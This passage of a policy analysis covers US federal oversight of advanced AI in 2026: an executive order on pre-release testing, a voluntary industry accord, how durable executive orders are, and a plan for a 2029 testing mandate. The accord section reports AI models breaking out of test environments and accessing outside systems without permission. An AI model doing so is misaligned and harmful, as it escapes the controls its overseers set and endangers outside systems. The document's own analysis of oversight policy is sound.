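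Companies can refuse to take part, and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that this could leave gaps. It also noted that the order provided no new money and that the Treasury had not specifically asked for any to run the clearinghouse. The Tech Force, a recruitment program that the order expands, had taken on only ten people by the time Trump signed it, according to Washington Technology.

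Experts at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, were divided over the order in *Reading between the lines of Trump's new executive order on AI* (deBlanc-Knowles, Bansal and colleagues, 2026). Tess deBlanc-Knowles welcomed clearer expectations for companies, since Anthropic had been forced to invent its own process for Mythos. But she worried that firms would not know whether to deal with the NSA or with CAISI, which had previously led this kind of testing. Sara Ann Brackett thought the clearinghouse would duplicate a national database of software flaws that was already underfunded and far behind in its work.

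The administration has also used more forceful measures alongside the voluntary arrangement. The Congressional Research Service noted that it had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities. Companies that saw this happen may not feel entirely free to refuse a request.

In early August, when the framework for voluntary reviews was due, the White House went through it with several large AI companies but would not publish it. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that smaller developers were unhappy and that critics feared the secrecy would give some companies a head start. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democratic co-sponsor of a bipartisan bill called the FRONTIER Act, argued that AI oversight "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned".

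### What returned from Biden's order

The Congressional Research Service found some tasks in the June order "similar to" those in the Biden order that Trump had revoked, though it did not list them. It also described a shift from AI safety, such as making systems act in line with human values, to AI security, such as protection against cyberattacks.

| Subject | Biden, October 2023 | Trump, June 2026 |
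|---|---|---|
| Models of concern | Interim threshold based on the computing power used in training | Classified threshold based on hacking ability |
| Developers' part | Compulsory reports on training, security and test results | Voluntary access for up to 30 days |
| Dangers covered | Weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control | Cyberattacks |
| Lead agencies for advanced models | Commerce Department, including NIST | NSA, Treasury and CISA; NIST consulted |
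| AI for finding software flaws | Trial in government systems | Clearinghouse with industry; wider use of defensive tools |
| Critical infrastructure | Safety guidelines | Security tools, including advanced models where appropriate |
| Civil rights, privacy and workers | Covered at length | Nothing |

Trump's approach brought back the use of AI to defend networks and the government's interest in seeing what the strongest models can do before their public release. It did not bring back the legal duty to report or Biden's concern with discrimination and jobs. In one respect it gives officials more than Biden's did, because they can test a model themselves, while Biden's order mainly gave them the results of companies' own tests.

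Trump's staff did not present any of this as a return to Biden's approach. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the fact sheet for the June order, still credited him with eliminating Biden's "overreaching and harmful AI policies". Dean Ball, who had drafted the AI Action Plan, opposed the June order because he thought it could lead to a licensing system. He guessed that officials had classified the testing process to hide their failure to agree on a better threshold than Biden's. Outsiders cannot check this, because the threshold is secret.

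### The accord of September 2026

Over the summer, Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and accessed outside systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta disclosed similar incidents during testing. On 29 September, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it, along with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

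The accord asks companies that train and deploy the most advanced models to set up four layers of control:

- monitoring of each model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks and any unintended hacking;
- an internal team that checks whether the monitoring works and whether staff fix the problems it finds;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
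- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from the others.

Large companies already supervise their accounts in much the same way. The companies also promised to meet regularly to agree on standards. The accord creates no new legal requirements, though it says governments might eventually write the measures into law.

Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the accord but called it only "a start", while Sacks, who did not sign it, presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. On the same day, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Internal controls are only useful if managers listen to the people who run them, which is presumably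 why the accord includes outside auditors and the board.

Biden had also used voluntary promises. In July 2023 seven companies, including four of the six that signed Trump's accord, promised the White House they would test their models internally and externally before release. Biden added compulsory reporting three months later. Trump has so far used only voluntary measures, but he has returned to a method Biden used, again without a change of president.

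Trump's order of 29 September renaming AI "super intelligence" went from a speech at the United Nations to his signature in about a week. In between, he asked his social media followers to choose between "super" and "superior" intelligence, and 65% of more than 50,000 votes went to "super". Stanciuc noted that the order cited no other consultation. The order exempts old rules, contracts and grants. The change required little and the president wanted it himself, so it needed neither a crisis nor a transition.

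### Did the crisis make the difference?

There is strong evidence that the crisis was the main cause of the June order. Trump had been president throughout, and Washington Technology identified Mythos as a major driver of the government's discussions. Mythos was dangerous because it could hack, and hacking ability is the only thing that makes a model "covered" under the order. Outside advisers had also warned Biden's officials about biological weapons, so an order based mainly on their earlier advice would probably have included those weapons. The accord added biological and chemical risks in September, but its clause on models that hack other systems again followed the latest incidents.

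Older advice made it easier to respond. The June order relies on CISA and calls for consulting the national cyber director, two offices that outside commissions proposed and Congress created. CAISI's 2024 agreements gave it a model for the three it signed in May. Companies had also built their own testing programmes, and Will LaRivee of the Atlantic Council argued that the order mostly formalised work already under way.

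This preparation had less influence on who took charge. Trump gave the most important decision to the NSA, which is far older than any of these offices, and reduced CAISI to a consulting role through its parent agency. Without CAISI, he could have signed much the same order, but the government would have had no agreements with the companies in May. The inherited institutions seem to explain how quickly Trump responded better than why he responded. Even with their help, he signed roughly two months after the Mythos announcement, about twice the 30 days officials will now have to examine a new model.

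Other cases show that a crisis may not be enough to change policy. Trump's staff merged the White House pandemic directorate into other units in 2018, and he did not restore it during 2020, when COVID-19 killed more than 300,000 Americans. Biden restored it on his first day. A president may accept a policy more easily in a crisis if it does not look like a retreat, and the June order let Trump call his new measures a cybersecurity programme.

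A crisis was not always necessary either. Both chambers of Congress had passed the defence bill creating the post of national cyber director by 11 December 2020, two days before SolarWinds became public. Reversals of policy on fetal tissue research also came when one party replaced the other, without a disaster first.

Transitions seem to matter more for measures that the incoming president or party already wants, while crises matter more for measures that a sitting president has ignored or opposed. This pattern comes from a handful of cases, chosen partly because new policy followed them. A proper test would also count the intrusions and accidents that led to no new policy, which are much harder to find.

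A transition can also decide who will be close enough to give advice when a crisis comes. Trump's 2024 transition gave Sacks his White House role, and he could still reach the president by phone in 2026. A researcher with a better proposal but no such connection would have had little chance of changing the draft in those 12 days, because the White House did not ask for public comments on it.

Alarm over Mythos has not yet moved Congress to act as September 11 did. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill in September 2025, about six months before the Mythos announcement, that would make the Energy Department run compulsory reviews of advanced AI systems. Hawley welcomed Trump's order and said he "would go farther", and several AI safety groups asked Congress to make the order's reviews mandatory. Like the Hart-Rudman proposal in the summer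 of 2001, the bill is written, but Congress has not passed it.

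## What makes a recommendation last?

If Congress passed Hawley's bill, a president who disliked it would need another act of Congress to repeal it, whereas Trump's successor could cancel his June order immediately after taking office. Policies that can be adopted quickly are usually easy to undo, but they can still last, and a law can go unused. Obama's 2015 sanctions for cyberattacks, also created by order, have outlasted three changes of president, while the White House pandemic office, which Congress wrote into law, stood empty for about a year.

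### How governments undo each instrument

| Instrument | What undoing it takes | Usual time |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order | Another order, or one line in a list of revocations | A day |
| OMB memorandum | A new memorandum or a withdrawal by the budget director | Weeks to months |
| Agency rule | A new rulemaking with public comment | A year or more |
| Recent agency rule | A resolution of Congress that the president signs | Weeks to months |
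| Statute | A new law | Years, if it happens at all |
| Any of these | No money, no staff or no enforcement | Immediate |

Revoking an executive order cancels the president's instruction, but what agencies did in response stays in place until they change it. An OMB memorandum can be replaced almost as quickly as an order can be revoked, because the OMB director doesn't have to consult the public. Trump's OMB replaced Biden's two AI memoranda 73 days after the inauguration. A statute can require the director to keep a memorandum on a subject, as the AI in Government Act did, while leaving most of its contents open.

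To reverse a finished rule, an agency has to start another rulemaking, take comments, build a record of its reasons and defend the result in court, according to AzPHA (2026), Arizona's public health association. An unfinished rule has much less protection, since new presidents routinely freeze their predecessors' drafts on their first day in office.

The Congressional Review Act of 1996 lets the House and Senate cancel a recent rule by simple majorities, without the 60 votes that most Senate business needs. The agency may not then issue a rule in "substantially the same form" unless a new law allows it, so cancellation leaves the agency with less freedom than if it had never finished the rule. The next Congress can also cancel rules completed from roughly August of an election year onwards. Because the president normally has to sign the resolution, the act matters mostly after the presidency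 changes party. Congress used it successfully once before 2017, 16 times in Trump's first two years and three times in 2021.

Courts sometimes protect less formal policies too. Deferred Action for Childhood Arrivals, an Obama policy that shielded people who had come to the country illegally as children, rested on a departmental memorandum. Trump's officials tried to end it in 2017, but the Supreme Court blocked them in 2020, partly because they had not properly considered the people who relied on the policy.

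A president can also leave a law in place and decline to enforce it. In 2025 Trump told the attorney general not to enforce the ban on TikTok, which Congress had passed by wide margins and the Supreme Court had upheld. Withholding money Congress has approved has a similar effect. A 1974 law restricts this, but by June 2025 the Government Accountability Office was investigating almost 40 alleged cases. It had issued eight decisions during Trump's first term and two under Biden.

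### How long executive orders survive

*To Revoke or Not Revoke* (Thrower 2017), one of the few statistical studies of the question, examines all the executive orders that presidents revoked between 1937 and 2013. It uses survival analysis to estimate the chance that an order will be revoked in a given year. Some of the predictors are fixed when the president signs the order, such as its legal basis, and others change over time, such as which party controls the White House and Congress.

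According to Foster's summary of the results in *Persistent unilateral action*, orders lasted longer when the later president's views were closer to those of the president who had signed them. They also lasted longer if signed while the other party controlled Congress. Thrower attributes this to presidents writing more moderate orders when they face a hostile Congress, which gives later presidents less to object to. How long an order lasted also depended on the strength of its basis in existing law and the political consequences the president faced.

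Lowande and Poznansky (2024), in *Executive action that lasts*, repeated the study and extended it to January 2021. They found 20 missing revocations and 65 orders matched with the wrong revoking president. A bigger problem is that a single Reagan order from 1986 accounts for about 23% of the revocations in the original data. It revoked more than 360 orders that the White House called "obsolete or inactive", and leaving it out weakens the study's main effects.

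With the errors corrected, Thrower's original model gave broadly similar results. But Lowande and Poznansky could make most of the main effects positive, negative or negligible by adding or dropping control variables. The effect of disagreement between the two presidents held up best.

Presidents revoked about 11% of executive orders during the next full term, and they have never revoked about three-quarters of the nearly 6,500 signed since 1937. A successor from the other party raised the chance of revocation in the next term by about 4.5 percentage points. More than half of all revocations came from presidents of the same party, and 29% from the president who had signed the order. Many revocations are therefore probably routine updates rather than policy reversals.

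Lowande and Poznansky themselves explain an order's durability by what the order does. Some orders sell land, release secrets, move staff or set property aside for a purpose, and a later president can't easily restore the earlier position by signing a new order. Presidents have revoked 21% of these hard-to-reverse orders and 30% of the rest. Hard-to-reverse orders were a majority until the early 1950s but have been only about one in five since Reagan. Orders that set up a task force or ask for recommendations count as easy to reverse, and technology orders often do these things. A signed lease for a data centre on federal land would be much harder to undo.

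Formal revocation is an imperfect measure of whether an order lasts, because an order can remain in effect after everyone has stopped following it, and a president can revoke one while keeping most of its content. *Between Two Fires*, a manuscript that also counts amendments, reports that presidents later altered half of all the orders issued between 1949 and 2013. They revoked 31%, amended 21% and superseded 9%, with some overlap. Fewer than 1% of the amendments essentially rewrote the order, so it seems unusual that Trump's staff rewrote so much of Biden's last cybersecurity order.

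Thrower's *Executive Order Formation and the Duration of Policy* raises the possibility that how an order is drafted affects how long it lasts. Andrew Rudalevige, who studied how the White House writes orders, found preliminary evidence that longer deliberation with agencies makes orders more durable. If so, an order that arrives finished from a think tank has missed deliberation that might have helped it last. Nobody has tested this directly on orders drafted by outsiders.

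### Strong supporters or strong instruments?

Statutes outlast executive orders, but Foster argues that legal form may explain less of the difference than people think. In his formal model, influential interest groups can get a bill through Congress, while weak groups have to settle for an order from a friendly president. When an unfriendly president arrives, the weak groups lose, and they might have lost even with a statute. Comparing orders with statutes therefore partly compares weak groups with strong ones.

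An order can survive if it strengthens its supporters while it is in force. Foster gives the example of cannabis. Obama's Justice Department told prosecutors not to spend resources on people complying with state laws that had legalised it, and a sizeable industry grew up. Trump's attorney general withdrew the instructions in January 2018, but two years later there was no evident return to federal enforcement. The argument fits the AI Safety Institute fairly well. Companies were already using its tests when Trump took office, and ABC News reported that OpenAI has since asked policymakers to give the institute's successor more money. This is only one case, though, and the companies may simply prefer a small voluntary centre to a regulator.

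### Late-term orders and the revocations of 2025

Limited statistical evidence suggests that orders from a president's last weeks are less likely to be revoked than others, despite their reputation for being short-lived. In Lowande and Poznansky's model, the odds of revocation in the next term were roughly half as high for orders from the end of a term as for others. But the variable was only a control, and the group includes routine business such as pay adjustments, so the result is weak evidence about the contested orders behind that reputation. Jason Loring and Liam Roth found in 2005 that new administrations had repealed only a small share of the rules issued in the last weeks of George H. W. Bush's and Clinton's terms. New officials have a great deal to do and little reason to spend time undoing something that nobody complains about.

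Revocations are most common in a president's first year, according to The Fulcrum. George W. Bush revoked 25 of Clinton's orders in his first year, Obama revoked nine of Bush's, and Trump revoked 11 of Obama's in 2017. On 20 January 2025, Trump revoked 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda at once. That count includes memoranda, so the comparison is not exact, but Trump also revoked them together in a list. Adding another order to a list takes almost no effort, so a president no longer has to consider an order worth individual attention to revoke it.

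Age did not offer much protection in 2025 either. Trump canceled directives up to six decades old, including Lyndon Johnson's 1965 order on equal opportunity in federal contracting, which presidents of both parties had kept. The statistical studies end before these cancellations, so their averages may understate the risk to an order signed now. Trump's successor will also have many orders to revoke, since Trump signed 217 in the first ten months of his second term, compared with an average of 46 a year over the previous five decades.

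### Thirteen recommendations compared

The table covers thirteen policies that outside advisers had recommended or that closely resembled their advice. Its partisan-label and users columns require judgement, and anyone filling them in already knows what happened to each policy.

| Policy | Instrument | Timing | Partisan label | Users who would miss it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST cybersecurity framework | Order, then a 2014 statute | Start of Obama's second term | Low | Companies and agencies that had adopted it | Lasted |
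| National cyber director | Statute | Transition, January 2021 | Low | Few outside Congress | Lasted, with little power |
| Security statements from software suppliers | OMB memorandum | Mid-term, 2022 | Low | Few; suppliers disliked it | Reversed |
| White House pandemic office | Statute | Mid-term, 2022 | High | Health specialists, but no agency or industry | Emptied, then partly returned |
| List of dangerous pathogen experiments | Agency policies | Election year, 2012 | Low | Officials who review grants | Lasted |
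| Fetal tissue research funding | Presidential memorandum | Third day, 1993 | Very high | Scientists with federal grants | Reversed, returned, reversed again |
| Screening of synthetic DNA orders | White House framework | Election year, 2024 | Low | Suppliers that already screened | Lasted, in a new version |
| Bioeconomy coordination | Order | Mid-term, 2022 | High | Few | Reversed |
| Inventories of government AI | Order, then a 2022 statute | Transition, December 2020 | Low | Congress, auditors and researchers | Lasted |
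| Reports from AI developers | Order | Mid-term, 2023 | High | A few officials | Reversed; voluntary testing in 2026 |
| AI Safety Institute | Department decision | Mid-term, 2023 | High | AI companies | Lasted, renamed twice |
| Data centres on federal land | Order | Six days before the handover, 2025 | Medium | AI companies | Lasted, without its conditions |
| Country limits on AI chip exports | Agency rule | Final week, 2025 | Medium | Few; Nvidia opposed it | Reversed |

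Putting a policy in statute seems to help it last, though less than people often assume. Three of the four policies backed by a law lasted without interruption, compared with four of the nine without one. The exception among the four was the pandemic office, which Trump's staff emptied without changing the law. The AI inventories survived the handover to Biden before Congress made them compulsory, so the statute can't explain why they lasted through that transition.

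The table does not support the idea that a policy needs an early start to last. Three of the four measures that came after an election or in a president's last weeks lasted. Biden's order on federal land was less than a week old when Trump took office, and Trump kept the idea. The order requiring reports from AI developers was nearly 15 months old, but Trump revoked it within hours of taking office. Time probably helps only when officials use it to finish something binding, and the Commerce Department had not finished its rule on those reports.

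Keeping out of party politics looks more useful. Five of the six policies with a low partisan label lasted, compared with only one of the five with a high label. The requirement for software suppliers is a counterexample, because Trump's budget office withdrew it even though few voters had ever heard of it. It was enough that the companies that had to comply knew about it.

Labels also change. CISA had support from both parties in 2018 but became a target for Trump's supporters after its director rejected claims of fraud in the 2020 election. Officials can remove a label too, as Howard Lutnick did when he dropped "safety" from the AI Safety Institute's name but kept most of its work.

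The factor most closely associated with a policy lasting is having users who would notice its loss. Six of the seven policies that an organised group relied on lasted, compared with one of the other six. The exception among the seven was fetal tissue research. Scientists in dozens of funded projects depended on the money, but they lost it twice because they had far less influence with a Republican president than the anti-abortion movement had. It seems to matter whether the users belong to the new president's coalition, or at least don't face opposition within it.

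Appointing a report's authors to office has a less clear effect on whether its recommendations last, because a president from the other party seldom appoints them. Lynne Parker, who worked on AI in the White House under both Trump and Biden, is the best example of how it can help. Gerald Parker, a former chair of the biosecurity board, is a counterexample, because the pandemic office stayed empty even after Trump chose him to run it. Career officials may matter more to a recommendation's survival than the people named on reports, since they are still there in the first week of a new administration.

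These patterns are only weak evidence. Policies with satisfied users also tend to stay out of party politics, and thirteen cases are too few to separate the two explanations. The sample also consists of policies that became well known, often because people fought over them, so it misses quiet policies that lasted for decades and those that ended without anyone writing about them. Five of the thirteen ended in reversal, a much higher share than the 11% of orders that presidents revoke in the next term, although the two measures differ. A fairer test would draw thirty recommendations at random from a list fixed in advance, such as the Solarium Commission's 82, and follow each through two changes of party.

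### A proposal for January 2029

Suppose a think tank wants the next president to require tests of the most advanced AI models before release. Developers of any model above a published threshold would give a federal centre 30 days' access before anyone else outside the company could use it. The centre would then publish a summary of what it found.

The function already exists in a weaker form, through the voluntary agreements that companies first made under Biden. In Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), a spokesperson called the 2024 agreements "ongoing", and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) thinks the reviews under Trump's June order may build on the same testing.

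The office that would do the work is less settled. In October 2026 the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House to report to Michael Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Cairncross left a month later. A memo that names only this centre could be out of date before anyone reads it, so memos should describe the task in enough detail for another office to take it on.

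| Date | What the authors need to do |
|---|---|
| 3 January 2027 | Start again in Congress, because any testing bill that has not passed lapses when the old Congress ends |
| Spring 2027 | Finish a draft order, a bill and a cost estimate, and find a sponsor in each party |
| Autumn 2027 | Press for money in the fiscal 2029 budget request, which is due from Trump in February 2028 |
| May 2028 | Send the testing record to the career officials whom agencies have named to run the handover |
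| June to August 2028 | Brief policy staff in both major campaigns, while the transition teams are still small |
| 1 November 2028 | Check, as far as outsiders can, that agencies have covered the programme in their briefing materials |
| 7 November 2028 | Election Day; send agency reviewers a version that fits on one line of a two-page summary |
| December 2028 | Try to get the bill into the annual defence law |
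| 20 January 2029 | The president signs the order |
| 21 March 2029 | Deadline for the testing framework, if the order allows 60 days |
| About May 2029 | The new president's first full budget request |
| 1 October 2029 | First day on which money from that request could arrive |

The budget dates are the easiest to overlook. The president's budget request is legally due on the first Monday in February, but new presidents usually miss that date, and Biden's came out on 28 May. Until October 2029 the testers would depend on whatever Congress provided for fiscal 2029, so advisers need to ask for that money under Trump. Matching the budget of the centre's British counterpart would cost about $80 million a year.

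| Instrument | Earliest effect | Gain | Cost in permanence or reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreements with companies | Already in place | Officials need no new powers | A company can refuse, and each new commerce secretary can renegotiate |
| Executive order | January 2029 | Speed and the president's attention | Probably voluntary for companies; a successor could revoke it in January 2033 |
| OMB memorandum | Spring 2029 | Agencies could buy only models that had passed through testing | Covers only sales to government; the next budget director can replace it |
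| Agency rule | 2030 or later | Binds companies, if a law supplies the power | Lawsuits; open to quick repeal by Congress if finished after about August 2032 |
| Defence law | December 2028, more likely December 2029 | Can require testing, publication and a permanent office | Needs votes from both parties, and the money comes separately |

Trump's June 2026 order is the obvious place to start. His officials finished its framework in about two months, so the March deadline is realistic. But CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House had still not released the framework on 10 September. Secrecy weakens accountability and also makes the framework less likely to last, since a hospital or bank can't come to rely on results it never sees. Biden's order shows the opposite risk, because its compulsory reports gave companies a reason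 to want it gone.

A memorandum on purchasing would give companies a commercial reason to take the tests, much as the security label for consumer devices does. It would also create users for the results inside government, because agency buyers would get used to asking for them. The next administration could still drop the rule, as Trump's did with the one for software suppliers. But developers would be sending a model to one laboratory, as they already do voluntarily, whereas software suppliers had to vouch for their own practices.

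Only a statute could secure publication against a president who would rather keep the results private. Bills and drafts from 2025 and 2026 offer three different models:

- The Great American AI Act would write the centre into law within the Commerce Department, under a director chosen by the secretary, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to hire licensed auditors, as Cybersecurity Dive reported.
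- The Hawley-Blumenthal bill, introduced in September 2025, would make the Energy Department's tests compulsory for any developer above a threshold of computing power (Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*).
- The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would provide for federal oversight of both the development and the deployment of advanced models.

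Recommendations could borrow one more feature from an October 2026 memo by the Federation of American Scientists. The memo objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the secret standard and decides which models meet it. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, check the assessments. These centres already work for the agencies involved and don't depend on money from AI developers. Sharing the work would also give more institutions a reason to defend it, though the memo makes its case on technical grounds.

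The defence law of December 2028 is the most attractive opportunity to put a recommendation into law, since the law that created the national cyber director also took effect during a transition. The finished text would have to reach the committees by the spring of 2028, before either party has formally chosen its candidate. Trump would also have to be willing to sign the provision, or two-thirds of both chambers would have to pass it over his veto.

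If that fails, the new president will have to choose in January 2029 between signing an order straight away and waiting for the defence law of December 2029. An order would start the tests within weeks, but it would also tie them to one president, which could make the bill harder to pass with votes from the other party. Waiting might produce a sturdier programme, but for almost a year companies could release several generations of models without a legal duty to submit any of them. With models improving as quickly as they did in 2026, the order looks like the better first step, provided that the bill goes to Congress in the same week and the order's title leaves out both "safety" and "super intelligence".
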